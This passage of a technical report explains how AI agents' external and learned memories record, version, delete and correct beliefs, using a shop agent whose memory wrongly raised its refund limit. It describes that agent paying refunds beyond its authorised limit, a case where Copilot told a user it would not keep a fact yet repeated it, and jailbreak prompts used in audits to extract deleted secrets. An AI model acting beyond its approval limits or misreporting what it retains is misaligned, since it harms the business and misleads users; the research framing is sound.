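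A memory entry needs more than one date when the agent learns of a change after it takes effect. Suppose the owner raises the limit to €75 from 1 March, but nobody tells the agent until 20 March. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a database that gives each fact two time spans. Valid time is when the fact was true, and transaction time is when the database held it as current. When a fact changes, the program ends the old version's transaction time and adds a new version, without deleting anything.

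An auditor could then look up both the limit that applied in the shop on 10 March, which was €75, and the limit in the agent's memory that day, which was €50. The lower limit in memory explains why the agent asked for approval of a €60 refund. The false €500 limit has no valid time, but its transaction time shows that the agent's memory held it for seven weeks.

According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), Zep's graph engine, Graphiti, keeps the same two timelines and marks a contradicted fact as expired instead of overwriting it. A language model decides which facts contradict each other (*LEDGER*, 2026), so it could still misread the supervisor's remark and expire the correct limit. But the manager would find €50 in the history with an end date beside it.

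The two time spans are accurate only if the program enters the right dates. In the bitemporal store, valid time typically starts on the date of the conversation in which the fact came up, and *LEDGER* makes the same simplification. Both would record the €75 limit as starting on 20 March, so the auditor would get the wrong answer about 10 March.

In Cloudflare's service, a new fact supersedes an old one, but events accumulate and never conflict. So if the manager corrects the refund limit, the event "Refunded €300 without approval" stays current, and a model could learn the old rule from it again.

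### The refund rule in three commits

Each commit in Letta's git repository has an author, a date, a message and a snapshot of the files, and Letta's agents write the messages themselves. A diff lists the lines that differ between two commits. Suppose the shop's agent works this way, and that its consolidation process deletes a weekly summary after drawing a lesson from it:

Suppose an agent keeps its refund policy in a file called `refund-policy.md`, which is under version control. On 2 December, in session 118, the agent changes "Refunds under €50 need no approval" to "Refunds under €500 need no approval" and commits the change with the message "Update refund limit". The commit records both versions of the line, along with the date and session, so a reviewer can see what changed and restore the old limit if the new one is wrong. If the agent had overwritten the file without version control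 or another copy, only the €500 limit would remain.

Commit 2   7 December    consolidation        "Add weekly summary"
  week-49.md
  + Paid refunds below €500 without approval, in line with policy.

Commit 3   28 December   consolidation        "Turn old summaries into lessons"
  week-49.md
  - Paid refunds below €500 without approval, in line with policy.
  lessons.md
  + Routine payments to customers do not need sign-off.
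```

The first diff shows that €500 replaced €50, which the manager could not learn from the current file. The third shows the lesson being added and the summary removed, which strongly suggests that a model derived the lesson from the summary. None of the diffs contains the supervisor's remark.

The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file. It traces the refund limit to session 118, so the manager knows which conversation to read, but it traces the lesson only to the consolidation process. Git records whatever author name a program supplies, so if every process commits under the same name, she learns little more than the date.

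She can also search the history with two commands listed in *GitOfThoughts* (2026), which uses git as an agent's memory. `git log --grep` searches the commit messages, and `git log -S` searches for changes to the content. Searching the messages for "refund" finds only the first commit, but searching the content for "€500" finds all three, because the third commit removed a line containing it. The second search therefore leads her to the lesson about routine payments, which searching the current files for "€500" would miss. If the process had kept the summary, the search would have found only the first two commits.

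Git also lets several processes edit the same memory. Letta runs its background consolidation in a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, so the main agent can keep working. Git then merges the two copies and reports a conflict if both changed the same line. In *Git Context Controller* (2025), a model writes a new summary when an agent merges two branches of its work. The summary could introduce a mistake, but the system keeps the detailed logs of both branches and labels each step with the branch it came from.

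Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, argues that a coding agent's memory should live in the version control of the project it works on. Commits would then provide a factual record, and the review that programmers already do before a merge would also catch bad memories. Guo develops Rekal, a product that works this way. The argument is plausible for software teams, but a shop doesn't have the same habit of reviewing changes. Guo also says the remaining problem is capturing reasoning, since git can't preserve what nobody saved.

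### Anthropic's memory versions

Anthropic's memory stores keep a simpler history. Every change to a document creates an immutable version that records whether the change created, modified or deleted the document. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of author: an agent's session, a person, an API key, and a service account (an identity for a program). When the author is a session, the version doesn't name the person who started the session, so the manager would have to look up session 118 to learn more.

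Anthropic provides no dedicated restore command. To roll back the refund limit, the manager retrieves the €50 version and writes its text back. This creates another version, so the history contains both the error and the correction.

Anthropic keeps each version for at least 30 days after it was written. It keeps recent versions for longer unless the document has been deleted. The consolidation process wrote the weekly summary on 7 December and deleted it on 28 December, so Anthropic may remove the version containing its text on or after 6 January, and the record of its deletion on or after 27 January. A manager who investigates in mid-January might find the record of the deletion but not the deleted text. Developers who need a longer history have to export the versions.

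### When old entries stay active

A complete history can mislead an agent that retrieves all of it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA* with streams of 160 tasks, each repeated with 50 random seeds. In the main test, a simulated agent had to choose a tool, and a hidden rule determined which one worked. The rule later reversed without a visible change in the tasks, so an agent relying on its stored successes would choose the wrong tool.

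Append-only memory kept every entry active. Last-write-wins replaced an entry with a newer one on the same subject. TEPA, the proposed method, withdrew an entry after enough contrary results and moved it to an archive that people could still read. The test on user preferences used a variant of TEPA that also tried out new entries before using them.

| Test | Append-only | No memory | Last-write-wins | TEPA |
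|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools, after the reversal | 21.0% | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Real files and tools, after the reversal | 20.3% | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences, after the reversal | 13.8% | 83.7% | Not given | 87.2% |
| Updated facts | 58.3% | Not given | 89.0% | 89.0% |

Last-write-wins did badly with tools because it saved only successes, so the old entry remained until the agent happened to find a tool that worked. In the last test, where the new facts were stated outright, simple replacement did as well as TEPA.

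Zhou and colleagues also explain when an old entry makes memory worse than useless. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves the old value, η the chance that it then follows it, and b the benefit it gets from the rest of its memory. Memory does more harm than good when:

ξη > b

If the agent retrieves the old value 80% of the time and follows it in half of those cases, the old value causes errors in 40% of tasks. The rest of the memory would have to raise the success rate by at least 40 percentage points to offset these errors.

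The first three tests used fixed programs instead of a language model, so they show what happens when an agent follows old entries but not how often a real model would follow them. A model that could see the dates might choose better. TEPA also depends on recognising that two entries concern the same subject, and it scored only 4% on a harder test where the agent had to combine several facts.

It would probably not have caught the refund rule, because TEPA withdraws a rule when its results are bad, and nobody objected to the €300 refunds.

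### What repeated rewriting loses

Rewriting can lose a large amount of text in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that worked on simulated everyday apps and had a model rewrite its entire memory after each task. At step 60, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite left 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no such memory.

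This is a single case, but it suggests a remedy. ACE, the system Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose, stores memory as separate numbered items. A model writes only small additions and corrections, and ordinary software merges them. A bad update can still damage an item, but it can't erase the whole memory.

Errors can also build up slowly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 grid puzzles that it could solve every time without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised the lessons after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%.

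To find out which part of the process did the damage, the researchers restricted what the model could do with the lessons it had already stored:

| Permitted changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite | 43.2% |
| Add only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete | 64.0% |
| Add only, without seeing earlier lessons | 70.0% |
| Keep raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewriting but allowing deletion raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Forbidding deletion as well lost most of that gain, so neither constantly rewriting lessons nor endlessly accumulating them worked well. The raw records did best, although Zhang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these records grow without limit.

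Stronger models had the same problem. Four recent models that managed their own memory with a coding agent all improved at first, but by step 400 they had fallen 10 to 22 points from their peaks. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished at 48%, above its 40% score without memory. Each of the seven published memory systems tested, including ACE, Mem0 and Letta, also declined from its peak in at least one setting.

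These experiments mostly concern lessons about how to do tasks, but one cause they identify also applies to the refund rule. When a model rewrites a lesson, it may drop the conditions under which the lesson holds. Over a sequence of 15 simulated science tasks, overgeneralised entries accumulated about five times as fast in a memory that combined lessons from all the tasks so far as in one built from the current task alone. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates a similar drift, in which repeated summaries turn a user's mild preference into a strong one.

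Consolidation can also drop the source of a claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models, using 350 pairs of conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated a claim, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise the agent to act on it, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unauthorised claims became memories that implied more authority than their source had. This happened in 17.8% of cases on average, and the remaining combination avoided it only because it stored none of the claims.

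In a test where the models had to keep the claim, explicitly telling them to preserve its source and any doubt about it cut the rate from 55.8% to 9.9%. A version history doesn't solve this problem, because it records which process wrote the memory, not who made the claim.

Rewriting can also harm facts that aren't in dispute. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. The model deleted facts about unrelated people and things, and for 13.3% of the facts, no version remained in the search results. In tests reported in *PACMI* (2026), a memory that a model rewrote in place produced correct answers to only 42% of questions about earlier values. Less frequent rewriting seems to help. *AtomMem* (2026) got better answers when it changed a fact only if new information logically contradicted it than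 when it updated the fact whenever more information arrived.

### A full history behind a short current view

The usual compromise is to keep the full history but show the agent only a short current view. Nguyen and colleagues describe Kumiho, a system that never changes a saved revision and marks the active one with a movable label. Qin's system gives the agent one current value for each settled subject and keeps the values it replaced. Filtering the retrieved text with this record reduced outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9% on questions about updated facts. The system also recovered from every saved error in a test where an overwriting memory could not.

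*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) surveys systems that choose the current value when new information arrives and others that choose it when the agent asks a question. Choosing when the information arrives is easier to audit because the manager can check the result before the agent uses it.

The consolidation process in Anthropic's *Dreams* guide follows this compromise. It draws on up to 100 past sessions and leaves the original store unchanged while people review the new one. The review matters because the model replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, which in the shop's case is false. Instructions to fix a particular sentence generally have no effect, so the manager has to edit the new store herself.

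Writing to a new store is the default, but Anthropic's *Dreams* API reference also describes a setting that writes the result into the original store, where the earlier text should survive only as old versions. Even with the default, a shop can lose its history after the switch. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the original store, and deleting it removes all its versions, so archiving is safer.

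A history is also hard to use if its descriptions are wrong. Git doesn't check a commit message against the change, so an agent could write "Tidy refund notes" on a commit that raises the limit to €500. *Lore* (2026) proposes using commit messages to record the constraints and rejected alternatives behind a change, which makes their accuracy more important. It also describes git-ai, which links each line of AI-written code to the agent, the model and the original conversation. A link like that would let the manager check the message against what the supervisor said.

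Large reorganisations make diffs hard to read. When Letta's tidying routine moves a note between files, the diff shows a deletion in one and an addition in the other. Git can often match the two if the wording is the same, but not if the model has rephrased the note. The authorship query then attributes most lines to the tidying process, and the change from €50 to €500 may be one line among hundreds. Reviewing is easier if the process moves text in one commit and changes its meaning in another.

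A version history also keeps text that someone wanted to erase. If a customer's bank details get into a git-backed memory, deleting the line leaves them in earlier commits. To remove them completely, someone has to rewrite the history in every copy of the repository. Anthropic lets developers redact an old version, which blanks its text and path but keeps the record of who changed it and when. They can't redact a document's current version until they replace that version or delete the document. Developers who have exported versions to keep them beyond 30 days have to erase the details from those copies separately.

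## Deleting or correcting one belief in text and vector stores

The shop's manager can easily delete the false refund rule once she finds it, and this ease of correction is the usual argument for an external store. But the old text may survive in a version history and in other copies that she never sees. A model may also have used the rule when writing summaries and lessons, or be able to infer it again from records that never state it.

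### Hiding, deleting and replacing

People use the word "delete" for several operations. Hiding an entry leaves it in the store but stops searches from returning it. Deleting an entry removes only that record. A more thorough deletion also removes whatever a model derived from the entry. Replacing an entry puts a true statement where the false one was.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the term "split forgetting" for a deletion that works in one place while the information survives in another. In their example, an old address passes from a record into a profile summary and a cached response, and deleting the record leaves the cached address behind. To avoid this, a deletion has to cover three sets:

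everything to remove = Seed ∪ Desc ∪ Restore

Seed is the set of entries that contain the information. Desc is everything derived from them, directly or through other entries, and Restore is anything that could bring them back, such as a backup. The formula doesn't include a method for finding all of these, and without complete provenance nobody can show that nothing was missed.

### The refund rule, copy by copy

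Suppose the shop's agent uses a vector store that also keeps past conversations, and the weekly summary is still there. The table shows what the manager has to do to correct the refund rule, and what she would have to do if the store contained a secret, such as a customer's bank details.

| Where the information is | To correct the refund rule | To erase bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | Keep it and add a clarification | Delete it |
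| Extracted fact | Change €500 to €50 | Delete it |
| Weekly summary | Correct the claim about policy | Rewrite it without the details |
| General lesson | Delete it | Delete it if it contains the details |
| Embeddings | Recompute them for the changed text | Delete them |
| Index entries | Check what searches now return | Rebuild the index |
| History | Keep it where the agent can't retrieve it | Redact it |
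| Backups | Repeat the correction after any restore | Overwrite them or destroy their keys |

The original message accurately records what the supervisor said. The mistake came when a model turned the remark into a rule, so deleting the message would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. But if the system extracts facts from old conversations again, it could repeat the mistake. The manager should therefore note in the conversation that nobody approved the change.

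The extracted fact needs only a new figure. The weekly summary, "Paid refunds below €500 without approval, in line with policy", is wrong only about the policy. The agent did pay those refunds, and the shop may need a record of them, so she should change just that part. She can delete the lesson that routine payments need no sign-off, because nothing in it is worth keeping.

Each entry also has an embedding, which a program must recompute when the text changes. Some indexes keep their own copy of the text, so a search might still return the lesson after the database has deleted it. The manager can check by rerunning the agent's question about refunds and reading the results. She should also check that the agent isn't answering from a cached response.

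The history keeps the old wording, which helps an auditor and does no harm as long as the agent can't retrieve it. Backups are a bigger risk. The manager corrected the limit on 20 January, so restoring a backup from 10 January would bring back the false rule. If the shop keeps a list of corrections separate from its backups, whoever restores a backup can see what to fix.

A model could also infer the rule again from the refund logs. The manager can't delete the logs because they are part of the shop's accounts, but she can mark each payment as a breach of the €50 limit.

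### What stays in the files

Many vector indexes don't remove a deleted entry straight away. In an HNSW index, searches for other entries may pass through the deleted one, so removing it would mean repairing the links around it. Instead, the software marks the entry as deleted, which is called soft deletion, and searches can pass through it but no longer return it. The entry's vector stays in the file until the software reuses the space or someone rebuilds the index. Until then, removing the mark makes the entry searchable again.

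Ordinary databases do something similar. When SQLite deletes a row, it normally marks the space as free, and the old text stays there until new data overwrites it.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much these leftovers reveal. They planted 35 invented secrets, such as a door code and a building manager's name, in long conversations and then deleted the messages that contained them. The text of all 35 messages remained in the free space of the SQLite file. They also removed the deletion marks from an HNSW index and compared its vectors with the true sentence and 99 decoys that had other codes and names. The true sentence was the closest match for 26 of the 35 secrets. This attack assumes that the attacker knows the sentence's wording, but the embedding inversion methods described earlier don't need that. Ameur and colleagues also cite the study *Ghost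 Vectors*, which found that soft-deleted vectors in HNSW indexes can be reconstructed.

A memory product may also keep deleted text on purpose. Ameur and colleagues gave Mem0 2.2.1 six messages containing three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They searched for memories about the secrets and deleted the three they found. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table, and the vector store's SQLite file also still contained the secrets.

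These leftovers matter little for the refund rule, since the agent can't retrieve them in normal use, and the history table would help the manager trace the mistake. Leftover bank details are a serious problem, because anyone who copies the files can read them.

### Copies that a model wrote

Completely deleting a message does not remove the copies that a model has made of it. In Ameur and colleagues' main experiment, a small model wrote 967 summaries and facts from five conversations with 2,795 messages in total. These contained the exact text of 14 of the 35 secrets and mentioned the subject of 22. When the researchers encrypted each message with its own key and then destroyed the key, the traces of the message left in the files became unreadable, but the summaries and facts still revealed something about 22 secrets. A larger model, run on ten conversations, copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly.

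Xu and colleagues describe an audit of the same problem. Its researchers hid invented secrets in 50 long chat histories, deleted them from memory and then tried to extract them with direct questions, indirect questions and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions). The agent had both raw messages and summaries of key facts. The table gives the extraction score for whichever of the two leaked more:

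| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted only the raw messages | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Also had the model write new summaries | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Purged everything, or left a marker in place of the secret | 0 | 0 |

Rewriting the summaries removed only about half of the leakage, so an operator who relies on rewriting should search the new summaries for the secret.

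A model might also guess a deleted fact, which would make the deletion look less complete than it was. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out with pairs of agents. One agent in each pair saw a secret code in a message that the system then deleted, and the other never saw the code. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one direct question recovered the code from 68% of the exposed agents in one set of 200 pairs and 64% in another. The unexposed agents never produced it. The summaries in this test joined the stored messages word for word, so the code was expected to survive. The percentages therefore measure how often a model will repeat a surviving copy, not how often real systems leave one.

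In another experiment, Saleh and colleagues left no complete copy of any code. Separate records contained the three parts of each code, and a public rule specified how to join them. Three small models reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes, depending on the model and the test set. When the memory lacked one part, the models never recovered a full code, but they often disclosed the other two parts.

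Saleh and colleagues then tested recall in a new session. In the 76 cases where the Qwen agent had already recovered the code once, it recalled the code again in all 76 if it had saved its answer to memory, and in 64 if it had saved nothing. Saving the answer made little consistent difference for the other two models. A filter that blocked the agent from saving the code prevented the extra recall but did not remove the copy already in memory. Testing a deletion by asking the agent about the subject can put the information back, so it is safer to run the test on a copy of the agent.

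Scoring such a test can also go wrong. In one version, the prompt asked for answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. The program recorded no recoveries for two of the models, although about three-quarters of their replies on one test set contained the code.

When Saleh and colleagues removed every summary made from the deleted message and rebuilt those that also drew on other messages, nobody recovered a code. Their benchmark had a complete record of which messages went into which summary, which few real systems have.

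### Following a provenance graph

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, built DeLLM, which keeps this record for conversations. In her example, a user mentions living in Paris, and the assistant later gives advice that depends on it. If the user deletes the remark and the assistant's reply to it, the later advice still reveals where the user lives. Ohrimenko found similar problems in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Copilot, for instance, removed a fact from its saved memories and told the user it would not keep it, but mentioned the fact again because it was still in the chat history.

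For every reply, DeLLM records which earlier messages were in the prompt. When the user deletes a message m, it also deletes every reply that had m in its prompt, every reply that had one of those in its prompt, and so on:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ whose prompt contained m

If message 1 was in the prompts for replies 2, 4 and 8, and no other prompt contained any of these four messages, DeLLM deletes messages 1, 2, 4 and 8.

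Most assistants include the latest exchange in every prompt, so each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting one message would also delete the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by adding at most five earlier messages to a prompt, chosen by similarity. This can reduce accuracy. On questions about 100 recorded conversations, a model with the whole conversation in its prompt got 84% right, and the same model with DeLLM got 79%. Another model's score fell from 76% to 69%. On a larger set of facts about invented authors, both models did better with DeLLM, possibly because their prompts contained less irrelevant text.

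The deletions did little damage to other facts in these tests. On a set of invented personal facts, accuracy on the facts that users asked to delete fell from 100% to 2.5%, about the same as a model with no memory. Accuracy on the rest stayed at about 100%. Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message that was similar enough to the request. To forget as much as DeLLM did, this method had to delete so many messages that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 25.8%.

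### Destroying keys instead of copies

DeLLM has to find each derived message before it can delete it, and it can't reach old backups. Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, uses cryptographic erasure to get round both problems. It encrypts every memory, so destroying a key makes all copies of that memory unreadable wherever they are. Separate keys for each memory would leave the summaries readable, as the experiment with the 35 secrets showed. Linera therefore computes the key of a derived memory from the keys of everything that was in the prompt when the model wrote it:

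key(summary) = H(key(message 1), key(message 2), …, own part)

H is a one-way function, meaning nobody can work back from its result to its inputs. Once the key to message 1 is gone, nobody can compute the key to the summary or to any lesson a model later drew from it. The summary's "own part" also lets the manager destroy the keys to the false refund rule and everything derived from it while keeping the supervisor's message.

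To be able to destroy the key to one message, Linera derives all the message keys from a tree of secret values. Each value in the tree gives the two values below it. Suppose that there are eight messages, numbered in binary from 000 to 111, and that the system has to forget message 010. It discards the value at the top of the tree and keeps three lower values:

- the value for 1, which gives the four keys from 100 to 111
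- the value for 00, which gives keys 000 and 001
- key 011 itself

From these it can compute seven of the keys but not key 010. Cryptographers call this puncturing. An attacker who stole every file and the remaining keys recovered none of the 35 secrets in the main experiment and none of the 71 in the larger one.

The price is that a derived memory becomes unreadable when the system forgets any message behind it, even one that had no effect on its content. If a memory depends on f messages and the system forgets a random fraction p of all messages, the memory's chance of surviving is:

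P(survives) = (1 − p)^f

If the system forgets 1% of messages, a memory that depends on four messages has about a 96% chance of surviving (0.99⁴), and one that depends on 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰).

In the larger experiment, the model could see earlier memories when it wrote a summary of each session. Forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories and cut the system's score for answering questions from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages brought the score back to 27.9. When the model instead extracted facts from four messages at a time, forgetting 1% erased only 3.8% of derived memories, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. A developer who expects deletion requests should therefore have the model write memories from short stretches of conversation. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages, and when Ameur and colleagues combined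 it with Linera, forgetting two messages left only one of its 11 memories readable.

Neither Linera nor DeLLM removes related information that the user gave separately. If the user in Ohrimenko's example also mentioned running beside the Seine, that message would remain in both systems, because no model derived it from the remark about Paris.

### Facts that survive without a copy

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (*MEMCUT*, 2026) tested how much separate messages can together reveal about a secret. They hid 456 fictional secrets in 15 conversations of about 2,900 turns each. One secret is that a company hired a firm owned by the wife of its finance chief. One message says so outright. Other messages, about ordinary business, establish that the company hired the firm, who owns it, whom the owner is married to, and what job the husband has.

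Two messages support each link, and a reader needs only one of the two. The secret therefore follows from 2⁴ = 16 different combinations of four messages. If D is the set of messages that state the secret, and S is any smallest combination that implies it, deleting a set of messages X makes the system forget the secret when:

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

X must include every direct statement and at least one message from every combination. Deleting both messages for any one link would break all 16 combinations. But no single message reveals the secret, so none looks like it needs deleting. A fact can therefore remain in a store that contains no summaries. In a check of the design, a model recovered 96–99% of the secrets from the combined messages and none from the best single message.

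The researchers tested five memory designs with four models. They first deleted only the direct statement. They then also searched for twenty related messages and had a model choose ten of them to delete. After each step, they gave the model whatever evidence survived and asked it a multiple-choice question about the secret:

| Memory design | Secrets recovered after deleting the direct statement | Secrets recovered after deleting ten more messages |
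|---|---|---|
| Single messages, word for word | 96–99% | 41–46% |
| Whole sessions, word for word | 97–99% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank (messages and daily summaries) | 93–99% | 72–76% |
| Nemori (rewritten narratives) | 85–94% | 52–57% |
| LightMem (merged summaries only) | 89–94% | 39–43% |

After the wider clean-up of the store of single messages, the surviving messages were enough to reveal the secret in 41–46% of cases, but the assistant's own search led it to the secret in only 8–11%. An operator who only asked the assistant about the secret would have missed most of these cases.

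The clean-up failed mainly because the search didn't find enough of the evidence. In the example about the finance chief's wife, the relevant messages ranked between 3rd and 141st for similarity to the request. The twenty candidates included two of them, but these belonged to different links, so deleting both still left four of the 16 combinations. With fifty candidates, the model found and deleted both messages for one link, which left no combinations. Zhang and colleagues suggest following the names of people and firms from one message to the next, since every relevant message in this example mentioned a name from the request.

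Zhang and colleagues deliberately built in several ways to recover every secret and gave the model the surviving evidence, which an attacker would have to find. The percentages in the table therefore don't estimate how often ordinary conversations reveal secrets.

The refund rule could survive in the same way. If the logs show refunds of €120, €300 and €480 issued without approval, a model could infer a limit of about €500 even after the manager deletes every sentence that states one.

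### How much the format matters

A program can delete exactly one entry from a vector store because each entry has its own identifier. In a text file, a false rule may be half of a sentence, and someone has to rewrite the rest. But a vector store also keeps an embedding and an index entry for every text, and soft deletion can leave both on disk. A folder of notes without an index has neither, though git and backups can still keep the old text.

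The number of copies seems to matter more than the format. After Ameur and colleagues made the deleted messages unreadable, the exact secret was still readable in the remaining text in 14 cases, but identifiable from the remaining vectors in only 8. Zhang and colleagues found that LightMem, which rewrites the most, was about as easy to clean up as the store that kept messages word for word. MemoryBank, which keeps both messages and summaries, was the hardest, though its search also turned up less of the evidence.

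None of these experiments tested a folder of Markdown files. But if a model writes weekly summaries and lessons into such a folder, it makes the same kinds of copies, and the manager has to find them all. That would be easier in a vector store that stored each message once and no summaries.

### Correcting a falsehood

The manager needs the agent to ask before it pays a €300 refund, which doesn't require making the €500 figure unrecoverable. Replacing the false rule with the correct one gives the agent a rule to follow, whereas if she only deleted the false rule, the agent would have no stored rule about refunds and might infer one from the logs. The two rules have almost the same embedding, so a search that used to return the false rule should now return the correct one.

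The evidence for replacement is indirect. Liu and Zhao prevented most of a model's errors by replacing a distorted memory with a correct one, and in *TEPA*'s test with updated facts, replacing old values worked better than keeping them active. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents sometimes recorded a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed. Editing these notes, which is close to what the manager would do with the supervisor's remark, made the agents rely on the claim less in later sessions. Deletion can work too, as it did for the island agent that built better towers after losing a false belief. No published experiment appears to have compared deleting a false memory with correcting it.

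The wording of a correction may also matter. In Ohrimenko's tests, models with ordinary memory mostly ignored requests to forget something. In the test on invented authors, one model's accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests may have reminded the model of those facts. So the manager should probably write "Refunds of €50 or more need a manager's approval" and leave out the €500 figure. This advice is only a reasonable guess, because the tests used requests to forget, not corrections.

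She also has to correct what the model derived from the rule. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent repeatedly wrote new skills based on its old ones. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the agent's lost performance. Also removing all the skills that descended from them restored more, but not all of it.

If an auditor asks which limit the agent used in December, the right answer is still €500. Xu and colleagues warn that a tester could mistake a valid answer about the past for a failed deletion. The manager can avoid this mistake by testing what the agent does. If a fresh copy of the agent still pays a €300 refund without asking, she should check whether the lesson about routine payments is gone, then look at the refund logs.

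## Deleting or correcting one belief in learned memory

If the shop's agent had learned the false refund rule through training, the manager could not open a file and change €500 to €50. The rule would be spread over many weights that also affect other answers, so setting some of them to zero could damage the agent's answers about deliveries and suppliers without removing the rule. Researchers have two main ways to change a single belief. Model editing calculates a small change to the weights that replaces one fact with another. Unlearning trains the model further until it stops giving the unwanted answer.

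### How ROME rewrites one fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model should continue with "Seattle". They added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made the model likely to lose the answer. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal state to its value from the run without noise. If restoring a state brings the answer back, that state probably carries the fact.

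The noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of giving the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately.

ROME treats a matrix W in that part as a store of keys and values. Multiplying W by a key, which represents the subject, gives a value, which represents what the model recalls about it. To get the key k* for a subject, ROME averages the layer's internal numbers over several texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer without changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. Finally, it changes the matrix:

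Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Ŵ is the edited matrix. C is the covariance of the keys, which describes how they are spread in a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that the edited matrix returns exactly v* for k*. Ŵ changes the values for the sampled keys less overall than any other matrix that returns v* for k*.

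A rank-one edit adds the product of a single column and a single row to the model's weights, so anyone who saved both could undo the edit by subtracting that product. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how this pattern, which ordinary training does not leave, can also help an auditor work out which layer somebody edited.

ROME suits the refund rule less well than it suits a fact about the Space Needle, because the rule has no named subject and depends on a number. Meng and colleagues did not investigate numerical or logical knowledge. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements by taking the key from the last token of a phrase that describes an action. Someone could try the same with "paying a refund without approval", but success with facts about landmarks is weak evidence that it would work.

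### How one correction spills over

The formula also shows why an edit affects other beliefs. For any other key k, the output of the matrix changes by:

Ŵk − Wk = Λ × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk

Suppose C is the identity matrix, so the sampled keys are spread evenly in all directions and C drops out of the formula. The key for customer refunds is (1, 0), and correcting the rule means changing the output for that key by (10, −5). The memory also stores a correct rule that the agent may pay supplier invoices under €500 without approval, and the key for these invoices is (0.6, 0.8).

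Overlap between the keys: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

Change for supplier invoices: 0.6 × (10, −5) = (6, −3)

The output for supplier invoices changes by 0.6 times the correction, although nobody meant to change it. The agent might now ask for approval of a €300 invoice, or the later layers might prevent the change from affecting its behavior. Only the output for a key at right angles to (1, 0) would stay the same.

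The covariance C reduces this damage for keys that are common in the sample. If the keys in the sample had ten times as much variance in the direction of (0.6, 0.8) as at right angles to it, the share that spills over would fall from 0.6 to about 0.09. But the sample comes from Wikipedia, which contains little about how a particular shop pays its suppliers, so ROME might protect the shop's rules poorly. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise traces unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations.

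### Rewording the question

ROME seemed to solve most of the problem in its original tests. Meng and colleagues used it to insert thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Edits succeeded in 100.0% of cases for the edited statement and 96.4% for paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

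These results come from 2022, and later work has shown that such tests are too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used edits to correct wrong answers that models had given. With realistic scoring, six editing methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of the questions for one model, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96%.

Part of the difference comes from teacher forcing. In a test that uses it, the program feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks whether the model predicts each next word. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong first name, the program supplies "Horacio" anyway and still gives credit for "Coppola". Earlier tests also cut off the model's output at the length of the right answer, which hid anything false that came after it. Yang and colleagues let the model write its own answer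 and stop by itself. This table shows the results for Llama-3-8B:

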